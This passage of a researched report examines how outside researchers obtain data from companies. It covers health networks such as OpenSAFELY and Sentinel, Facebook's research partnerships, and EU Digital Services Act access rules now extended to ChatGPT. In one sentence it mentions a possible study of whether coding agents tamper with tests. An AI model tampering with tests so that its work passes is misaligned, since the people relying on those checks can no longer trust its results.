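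OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every run. If a team tried 40 versions of an analysis and published only the most striking one, other researchers could find out. A company that publishes aggregates about its own users rarely lets readers check this. Some academics may dislike showing competitors what they are working on, but that seems a modest condition for access to the medical records of millions of people who did not individually agree to each study.

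The records are pseudonymised, meaning codes replace names and other direct identifiers. This alone gives limited protection, since a rare illness and a date of birth may be enough to recognise someone. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* explains that running the analysis in the vendor's data centre avoids sending large volumes of potentially identifying data elsewhere. Data from other organisations, such as official death records, are sent to the data centre for linking.

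The platform's best-known study, *OpenSAFELY*, linked the records of 17,278,392 adults to 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19. That is about one death per 1,580 adults, so a sample of 100,000 would have contained only about 63 deaths, too few to separate the effects of age, poverty and a dozen illnesses. An initial report covered 5,683 deaths up to early May 2020, and the team could extend the analysis as more people died.

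Men had a hazard ratio of 1.59 compared with women. Compared with white people, the ratio was 1.48 for Black people and 1.45 for South Asian people, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including deprivation and existing illness. Risk rose steeply with age and deprivation, and was higher for people with diabetes or severe asthma.

These are associations, and the records lacked details such as how much each person had been exposed to the virus at work. But *Risk factors for excess all-cause mortality during the first wave*, which used a different database of English primary care records, counted deaths from every cause and reached broadly comparable results on ethnicity.

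OpenSAFELY depends on one supplier, TPP, whose software holds the records of about 24 million people, roughly 40% of England's population. According to *Risks of covid-19 hospital admission and death for people with learning disability*, the data include coded diagnoses, drugs and measurements such as blood pressure, but not the free text that doctors type.

That exclusion makes the method harder to transfer to chatbots, because nearly everything in a chat log is free text. A researcher can count patients with the code for diabetes without reading anyone's notes, but to count conversations about suicide, someone must first sort the conversations into categories. OpenAI's ChatGPT study used a language model for this, but if outsiders can work only with a company's labels, they inherit the labelling model's mistakes. To avoid this, they would need to run their own classifiers on the original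 text, and the staff checking the results would have to make sure they contained no passages from conversations.

### Sentinel: one question, many data holders

Americans' medical data are spread across many insurers and health systems, and no single organisation holds enough to study rare side effects of drugs. In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a surveillance system, which became Sentinel. Participating organisations, called data partners, each keep their own records and control who can use them, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*.

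Each partner first converts its billing data and health records into a common format, as *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) describes. The same program can then run everywhere without changes. Slides from the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) set out what happens to each query:

1. A user writes the query as a computer program and submits it.
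2. The data partners retrieve the program.
3. Each partner reviews it and runs it on its own records.
4. Each partner reviews the results.
5. The partners return the results over a secure network.
6. The coordinating centre combines them.

In a hypothetical example, the FDA wants to know how often a new blood pressure drug causes a dangerous swelling of the throat. One insurer reports 80 cases among 400,000 users, and another reports 35 among 100,000. Together they have 115 cases among 500,000 users, or 2.3 per 10,000, and neither insurer has identified any patients. But the rate is 2.0 per 10,000 at the first insurer and 3.5 at the second. The FDA would have to send another query, or ask the second insurer to look at individual records, to find out whether that insurer's patients are sicker or its doctors use the diagnostic code more freely.

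The partners usually provide summaries, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System* reports that the network gathered information on more than 300 million patients between 2000 and 2019, but new data were still arriving for only about 70 million of them. Sentinel is therefore better suited to studying side effects that appear within months than the slow failures that the hip registry follows for decades.

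Independent researchers can make little direct use of the Sentinel Initiative, which exists mainly to answer the FDA's questions. The Initiative says it has no way to support collaborations that researchers initiate. Universities, non-profit organisations and drug companies can ask questions through a separate programme called IMEDS.

A similar network of AI companies could make their statistics comparable. With a shared format and query, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic would calculate programming's share of use from the same denominator. However, an AI company would be answering questions about its own product, so it would have more incentive to interfere than a health insurer, which has little reason to protect a drug's reputation. Under Sentinel's rules, the company could inspect both the query and the results before returning anything, so an auditor would need to confirm that each company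 had run the right program on all the relevant records.

### Registries of AI in the clinic

In November 2024, the American College of Radiology, the US professional body, launched Assess-AI, a registry to monitor how AI imaging algorithms perform in everyday use. Radiology accounted for more than 75% of the 1,016 algorithms that the FDA had cleared by then, according to Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*.

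For each scan, the registry can collect the algorithm's result, details of the patient and the examination, and information from the radiologist's written report. It then compares the algorithm's result with the report. Axis Imaging News says that participating facilities can also see how their results compare with national benchmarks and whether an algorithm's performance is stable.

Stability matters because an algorithm can get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose a program for spotting bleeding in the brain matches radiologists' readings on 95% of scans, but on only 88% in the month after a hospital installs a new scanner. A test before purchase could not have revealed this decline. The hospital's radiologists might notice a few odd results, but the registry could show them that the decline began with the new scanner and that other hospitals using the same program had no such problem.

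Agreement with a radiologist is a weaker measure than a revision operation. If the program and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry counts that as agreement. If the radiologist sees the program's answer before writing the report, they may agree with it more often than they would have independently. Linking the scans to later diagnoses would catch some of these errors, as the hip registry catches failures by matching a second operation to the first.

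Participation is also voluntary and still limited. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing contracts or joining. Hospitals that volunteer early probably have better technical staff than most, so the same algorithms may perform better there than elsewhere.

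In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) published a technical framework for Assess-AI and approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a guideline with steps for facilities to follow (ACR, 2026). Neither document lists underperforming products, whereas the hip registry publishes such a list every year.

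## Facebook's voluntary partnerships with academics

Facebook held records about its own product, whereas the hospitals and insurers in the medical networks mostly hold records about other companies' products. Academics needed Facebook's permission to study its records, and it gave that permission on a large scale twice. The first partnership, Social Science One, supplied summary data about the links people shared on Facebook. The second let academics design experiments on the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US election. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021, after the experiments but before their results were published.

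### A commission between Facebook and the researchers

In March 2018 Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, asked Facebook executives to share more data with academics and left without a commitment. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke a few days later. The political consultancy had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic, who had collected it through a quiz app. Financial Advisor's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject* reports that Facebook soon called King.

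The scandal also gave Facebook reasons to share less. In early 2018 it restricted its application programming interface (API), which outside software uses to request data, and it later paid a $5 billion fine.

King designed the partnership with Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019), they wrote that companies would not give any one researcher both full access to their data and freedom to publish. Social Science One therefore split access and publishing rights between two groups. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever it needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish from what it saw. Other academics would apply for particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval.

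The commission would vouch for the data and reject proposals that touched on trade secrets or lawsuits. If Facebook withheld information it had promised, the commission had to say so publicly. Eight foundations with different politics jointly funded the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised peer review. Facebook had no say in which researchers received data, although it and the foundations appointed the first co-chairs.

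### Twenty months to release the data

King and Persily expected to have the data ready in about two months. *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Schrage and Nayak, 2019) named more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions as the first to get access, but the main dataset did not yet exist. By August 2019 the funders were complaining that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been led to expect, and that some could not complete their projects. According to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), the funders recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the rest by 30 September.

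Facebook released another dataset that September, but the Hewlett Foundation (2019) and its fellow funders decided not to extend their support. Social Science One described an interim dataset that covered about 32 million links but counted only public shares. It could show, for example, that users had shared a false story 50,000 times, but not how many people had seen it or how old they were.

In December the project's European advisers and its two co-chairs published a protest through Social Science One, calling the situation "untenable". They also asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data, because every finding depended on trusting the company to provide complete and accurate records.

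The funders disagreed about Facebook's motives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* quotes one funder, Arnold, who was not convinced that Facebook had acted in bad faith but found it hard not to be somewhat cynical. Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute was confident that everyone had acted in good faith.

In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily mostly blame legal caution and inadequate technical systems. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing individual-level data, even without names. They thought this was wrong but acknowledged that Facebook would pay the penalty if a court disagreed with them. Their account is fairly credible because they had spent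 most of those twenty months arguing with the company and had little reason to excuse it.

As a compromise, Facebook used differential privacy. In February 2020 it released data on 38 million links, adding random noise to the counts of how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each one. It broke these counts down by features such as age and gender and, for Americans, estimated political leaning.

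The noise made small counts almost useless. *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023) gives its standard deviation as 2,228 for each count of views, so a true count of 1,000 could easily appear as 3,000 or as a negative number. Adding many counts together largely solves the problem because the errors partly cancel. For 10,000 counts of 1,000, the true total would be 10 million and the typical error about 223,000, or 2%. The dataset could therefore support comparisons between broad types of news, but not the study of one obscure story among one small group.

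### Half of American users were missing

In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that the US data it had given them covered only about half of its American users. The data left out everyone who interacted too little with political pages to receive a score for political leaning. Researchers had been using it for about two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Facebook said the data for other countries did not appear to be wrong.

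Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the discrepancy when he noticed that the researchers' dataset did not match the figures in a report Facebook had published in August on the most widely viewed content on its platform. He had also signed the 2019 protest asking for independent verification. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised on a call with 47 people. One of them, Megan Squire, said every project represented there was at risk and some were "completely destroyed".

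The error affected some published studies less. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) compared how often Americans saw and shared credible and low-credibility news. The faulty data contained about 77% of the shares and 59% of the views in the corrected version, which suggests that the missing users were less active than the rest, particularly in sharing. When the team repeated the analysis with the corrected data, many estimates changed slightly but the main patterns remained. Users still shared articles from credible sources more than 5.5 times as often as articles from low-credibility ones.

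Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) found in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that older and more conservative users were more likely to see potential misinformation. They later added a note limiting their results to the half of users that the data covered. Their agreement allowed them to use the data only on Facebook's servers. Even before adding the note, they had warned that Facebook could change the dataset or end their access at any time, which would leave them unable to reproduce their own work.

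A third team had been studying a different flaw, which Facebook had disclosed. The dataset included only links shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely than other content to reach that threshold. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their earlier paper, compared the dataset with a representative sample of internet users in December 2018. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the sample, 10% in the faulty dataset and 7% in the corrected one, so the threshold distorted this estimate more than the hidden error did.

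The error had also made Facebook look worse than it was, which weakens the suspicion that the company was deliberately undermining the work. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) attributes that suspicion to one researcher.

The commission's access to Facebook did not prevent the error or expose it quickly. Giglietto found it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures. An outside group that receives summaries from an AI company could similarly check them against the company's regular public statistics, unless both came from the same faulty extract.

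Researchers kept using the corrected dataset. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) used it to study how Facebook amplified 130,448 widely shared links between 2017 and 2022.

### Experiments during the 2020 election

Meta offered academics a closer collaboration to study the 2020 election. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas led the outside team, whose members came from scholars already connected with Social Science One. The team worked with Meta's researchers on a planned series of about 17 papers. The table draws on the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* and an interview by Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

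| Part of the work | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Questions and study designs | Academics chose them, but Meta could reject a design on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds |
| Money | Meta paid for the studies, and the academics took no money from Meta |
| Raw data on individual users | Only Meta staff had access |
| Analysis | Academics chose the methods and checked the code, while Meta staff worked with the raw data |
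| Findings and wording | Academic lead authors had the final say |
| Order of the papers | Both sides agreed on it, with Meta staff guiding the choice |

The team preregistered the studies, recording its research plans before seeing the results. This was especially useful because it left Meta staff less room to choose a flattering analysis of data the academics could not open. The academics could also watch over a shared screen while Meta researchers tried different analyses. But neither safeguard would necessarily have revealed whether the data was incomplete, as the Social Science One dataset had been.

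*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the algorithm that orders posts in users' feeds affected their politics. The researchers studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned some to see the newest posts first for three months, while the others kept the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

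Three months is a short time to change political attitudes, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought an election was the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation. The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends still had the algorithmic feed, so the result does not show what would happen if Facebook switched everyone to a chronological one.

Another paper in the series used aggregated data to study whether conservatives and liberals saw different political news. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* disputes the claim that Facebook's ranking increased this separation. Ranking appeared to increase it when the analysis grouped links by website, but not when the analysis treated each link separately. A site such as YouTube looks politically mixed even if nearly everyone who watches a particular video is on the same side. Counts of chatbot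 conversations could have the same problem if a company grouped them too broadly.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the academics as independent "by permission from Meta" and concluded that the project was "not a model" for later collaborations.

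One team asked Meta for individual-level data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said they regretted the lack of network data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used some. Another paper in the project was using a different kind from the one Meta had refused. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Outsiders may therefore miss data they don't know to ask about.

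Meta staff also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to have the smallest effects. That order suited the company, but experiments were also quicker to analyse because they required combining fewer kinds of data. Wagner did not regard the order as proof of manipulation.

Some of those involved judged the arrangement more favourably. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence. Andrew Guess, a lead author, called the studies a successful model in an announcement from Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to several researchers and Wagner, Meta supplied nearly all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. This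 is good evidence that Meta did not dictate the findings, but the company could still refuse to take part in future projects.

Meta could also choose how it publicised the findings. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the findings added to evidence that its platforms' main features did not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg was claiming more than the papers showed, and the journal *Science* also objected. Few serious researchers had argued that social media was the only cause, and a three-month experiment could not measure the effect of using Facebook for ten years.

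### The feed changed during the experiment

In 2024, critics including Anthony Paik, a sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, raised a problem with the feed experiment in *Science*. Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election as an emergency measure, so participants who were meant to keep their usual feed did not have it throughout the experiment.

Using another dataset from Meta, the critics found that views of trustworthy news had risen relative to untrustworthy news between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. This period overlapped with the experiment, in which the algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, the difference might have been smaller in an ordinary month.

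The original authors published a reply alongside the critique. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them much. The public announcement makes it hard to argue that Facebook hid the changes from the academics, but readers of the paper still needed to know about them.

Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the two feeds as they operated during those months, but the result may not describe Facebook's normal algorithm. Researchers studying a chatbot would face the same problem if the company changed the model or its safety filters during a study, so they would need a dated record of those changes as well as the conversations.

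### The closure of Twitter's free interface and CrowdTangle

Facebook and Twitter (now X) also offered research tools that required no special partnership, but later withdrew them. Twitter's relatively open API had made it a favourite subject for misinformation research. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the company ended free API access for academics in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow posts from public pages. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports that Meta set up no research partnership for that year's US election.

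Companies have legitimate reasons to close tools like CrowdTangle, including maintenance costs and the risk that someone will misuse data, as Cambridge Analytica did. But a team that had planned to use CrowdTangle to compare the 2020 and 2024 elections lost access before the second vote. In Europe, researchers can now request some non-public platform data under the Digital Services Act, and a company cannot remove that legal route by closing a tool.

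## Europe's Digital Services Act: Article 40 and its extension to ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 requires the largest services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children's safety. A national regulator can order a company to provide the data, whereas Facebook could previously decide for itself whether to work with academics. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, extended these rules to ChatGPT. Researchers have been able to request companies' non-public data since late October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved a request.

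### Public and non-public data

Article 40 applies only to services the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Act separates very large online platforms, such as TikTok, from very large online search engines (VLOSEs), such as Google Search, but both have the same duties towards researchers.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts or product listings. Researchers apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, protect any personal data, and request only the data they need to study a systemic risk. Academics and researchers at non-profit groups both qualify. The company must provide access without undue delay, and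 in real time where technically possible.

Researchers need a legal right to public data because nobody can copy a million posts by hand, and companies often forbid automated collection. In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin that investigates automated systems, joined others in asking six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries. A similar list had helped Fabio Giglietto discover that the data Facebook gave researchers left out half of its American users.

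Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of detailed rules made under the Act, sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers can request. These include the content individual users saw and how they reacted to it, the results of tests comparing two versions of a feature, and logs of changes to moderation systems. A change log would have helped readers of Facebook's 2020 feed experiment, which ran while the company was temporarily altering its algorithm.

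To obtain non-public data from a company, researchers need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" for one specific project and request the data on their behalf. Every EU country has such a regulator, called its Digital Services Coordinator, but the one in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most large services, that country is Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025) says that the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated.

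### A rejected request for TikTok data

Three researchers at two Dutch universities wanted to know whether paid political content on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. As Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed*, the team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for non-public records, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

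The team had to link its project to a systemic risk on the Act's list, which covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being. The link to elections was easy to make, and the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. It would be harder to link a study of whether coding agents tamper with tests to a listed risk, because a resulting software error, such as a wrong payslip, is not obviously a risk to society as a whole.

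The applicants also had to prove that each researcher belonged to a research organisation, disclose the project's funding, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. They had to explain why the project needed these specific data from this period, and how the universities would keep the data secure. Researchers who request data available elsewhere must also justify that, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable.

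Applicants can file directly with the regulator that will decide, or with the regulator in their own country, which adds an initial assessment and forwards the application. The team filed with the Dutch regulator. Its assessment was only a non-binding opinion, and the whole procedure took place under Irish law, not Dutch administrative law as the team had assumed.

The researchers had applied on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it met only two of the seven conditions, those on funding and relevance to a systemic risk. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because its documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The regulator also wanted more evidence of independence and data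 security, better reasons for the choice of data, and a clearer account of what the team could publish without exposing personal information.

Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, because they prepared the application like a bid for a research grant rather than a legal request that someone might later challenge in court. They also applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance. They advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which will be easier at a large university than a small one. They still defend the strict standard, because they think data this sensitive should not leave a company without serious safeguards.

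### What happens after approval

When a regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that describes the data, sets start and end dates for access, and specifies how the researchers will get the data. The company might send them a copy of the data. For more sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure environment, run by the company or someone else, whose operator logs each researcher's access and provides enough computing power for the study.

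The company must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it cannot impose its own limits on standard analysis tools. Users of Facebook's link dataset had no such legal guarantee.

A company can ask the regulator to amend the request on two grounds. The first is that it does not have the data, perhaps because encryption prevents it from reading them. The second is that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator then considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned form of access already prevents it. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial concerns can justify tighter access conditions but not an automatic refusal.

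If the company disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and if mediation fails, the decision stands. Either side can still go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to request the data | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
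| Company proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| Company and regulator agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, the researchers would wait about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. That delay is tolerable for a study of how a platform affects teenagers over several years, but too long for one meant to correct a problem during an election campaign.

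### The first year's results

Of the 116 researchers who answered the Irish regulator's 2025 survey, 103 planned to apply for data under Article 40(4) within a year, and they expected to submit 602 applications in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect, regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most of them concerned social media and that AI features were among the subjects.

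The survey probably attracted the most enthusiastic researchers, so 602 was likely to be too high. The work of applying must also have put some people off, especially since anyone comparing several platforms has to apply separately for each.

None of the applications had succeeded by 16 September 2026, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, spoke at a conference in Hamburg. According to Bruns's notes on the talk (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026), Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they even consider approval. A reasoned request requires an approved application, so companies had not yet had to answer one. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, had predicted that the first Irish request would come soon.

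Article 40(4) should have come into operation in February 2024, when the rest of the Act became fully applicable. By September 2026 researchers had waited 31 months for it to produce any data, compared with the 20 months or so that Facebook took to deliver the main dataset it promised Social Science One. Some delay is normal when regulators start a new procedure, and the Dutch team's experience suggests that weak applications explain part of it.

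The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The other breaches concerned misleading verification badges and X's advertising archive. The Commission had already accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress that included access for researchers. In October 2025 it also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to provide adequate access.

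These cases show that a company takes a real financial risk if it ignores Article 40(12), but not what the Commission would do if a company resisted a reasoned request for non-public data.

An individual researcher has fewer ways to enforce the rules. The Commission looks for systematic failures and does not give an opinion on single complaints, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. EU case law has not settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaking the Act, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

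### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

Article 40 applied to some AI products before the Commission designated ChatGPT, because it covers AI features inside services that were already designated, such as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. In the week the new rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google.

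If people stop clicking through from Google's summaries, news sites lose the visitors who fund their reporting. A publisher can count its own visitors, but only Google knows how many people saw a summary and didn't click through. As with the crash reports that omit mileage, outsiders can see some of the events but not the total they need to calculate a rate.

AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes tests in September 2025 in which several summaries stated that Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor. Google had claimed it would not show summaries on political topics. The summaries appeared less often in later tests, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint that it and other groups had filed with the German regulator in September. Ferrari (2025) reported that Google had sent the Commission a risk assessment before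 launching AI Overviews in the EU. AlgorithmWatch complained that the details remained unknown.

AlgorithmWatch sent its request to Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator makes the final decision and would normally have had until about late February 2026 to do so. AlgorithmWatch may also have to prove that it is eligible. Weller described Article 40(4) as open only to researchers at academic institutions, while AlgorithmWatch says non-commercial research organisations can apply. The EU's definition of a research organisation extends beyond universities, but a group that also campaigns may have to show that research is its main purpose.

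The request's current status is not entirely clear. On 4 September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher. But they linked to the October 2025 announcement, which reports only that the group had requested data, and Weller said twelve days later that regulators had not approved anyone. AlgorithmWatch had therefore most likely received no data from Google by then.

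The group had already waited longer, 20 months, for the detailed rules it needed for a data request. It made that request on 17 February 2024, the day the Act became fully applicable, asking for data about the use of chatbots before that June's European Parliament elections.

### What counts as data

Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this gap by treating data as numerical, anonymised aggregates that they have defined in advance. Under that definition, TikTok could have offered the Dutch team monthly counts of removed posts but withheld the posts themselves and its moderators' guidelines. Researchers who study language or culture would lose the most, because they need to read the material.

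The delegated act supports a broader reading because its examples include individual users' histories. However, those examples appear in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret a law but does not impose duties. Companies also argue that the records are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a good answer for public posts, but less convincing for records that no customer can buy, such as abuse reports or private conversations.

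Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, and applicants can request data that the catalogue leaves out. According to Bruns' notes, Weller said the catalogues were so far underdeveloped and highly superficial. The outside observer of Meta's election project had faced much the same problem.

Privacy law adds further uncertainty. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on how the Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) has sections on illegal content, deceptive design, advertising, recommendation systems, minors and systemic risks, but none on researcher access. According to the guidelines, a company that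 identifies systemic risks will probably have to formally assess the privacy risks, and the regulators responsible for the two laws should consult each other.

The delegated act states that Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on the company, and the GDPR allows a company to process personal data to meet such an obligation. A company that receives a reasoned request would therefore find it much harder to argue, as Facebook did to Social Science One, that European privacy law rules out sharing individual-level data. The researchers still need their own legal basis under the GDPR, with extra conditions for sensitive information such as health or political opinions.

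### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026). That is more than three times the threshold.

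OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must give vetted researchers access to internal data, assess and reduce systemic risks, publish an archive of its advertisements and undergo an annual independent audit. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that the companies choose their own auditors, which makes researcher access more valuable as a check. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

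The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and it allows results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web and present what it finds as prose. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) considers it defensible for that reason to designate ChatGPT as a search engine, even though lawmakers designed the Act for services that pass on other people's content and a chatbot also writes its own. Mast, a legal scholar at Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research, adds that many people already use chatbots as search engines.

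The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, a label that comes with limited liability for content users upload. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, and might have suited OpenAI.

OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, as several other companies have. The retailers Zalando and Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, and in October 2026 the court rejected a case brought by the adult site Stripchat, according to Peers. All three contested their designation as platforms, so a dispute over whether a chatbot is a search engine would raise a new question.

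### Whether ordinary chats count

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it combines search with conversation. Two days after the announcement, Mast noted that the Commission had not published the decision, only a short press release. The wording matters because researchers can use Article 40(4) only to study systemic risks from the designated service, or the company's efforts to reduce them. If ordinary chats fall outside the company's duty to assess risks, researchers have little basis for requesting those chats.

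According to Stan, who draws on reporting by Politico, a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election is probably using the part of it that the Act covers. A conversation about whom to vote for may fall outside the Act, although ChatGPT could spread misinformation there too.

Article 34 could cover chats as well as search. It requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could qualify as one. They acknowledge a precedent against this reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. The user figures also support a narrow reading, because OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of search, not of ChatGPT as a whole.

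ChatGPT is harder to divide than Snapchat, however. The same model can write an answer with or without searching the web, and a single conversation can contain both kinds of answer. If OpenAI changes how the model handles political questions, its search answers may change too. Assessing the search function while ignoring the model that writes its answers would make little sense.

But this argument does not necessarily extend to every private chat. The model and its safety filters could count as related systems because they shape search results, while a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches would not be covered. This middle position seems the easiest to defend on the facts published so far. Researchers could then request records of changes to the model, but they might not get the conversations those changes affected most.

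### A request about election answers

Suppose a university team wants to study what ChatGPT told people before a national election in April 2027. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would decide on the team's application. If the team applied on 4 January, the regulator could take until about the end of April, when the election would be over. The data could still help OpenAI and regulators prepare for the next election.

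| Data requested | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of election questions that led ChatGPT to search the web | Secure | Search is the designated service, and elections are a listed risk |
| Websites cited in the answers, and how often users clicked on them | Secure | Choosing and ranking sources is central to search |
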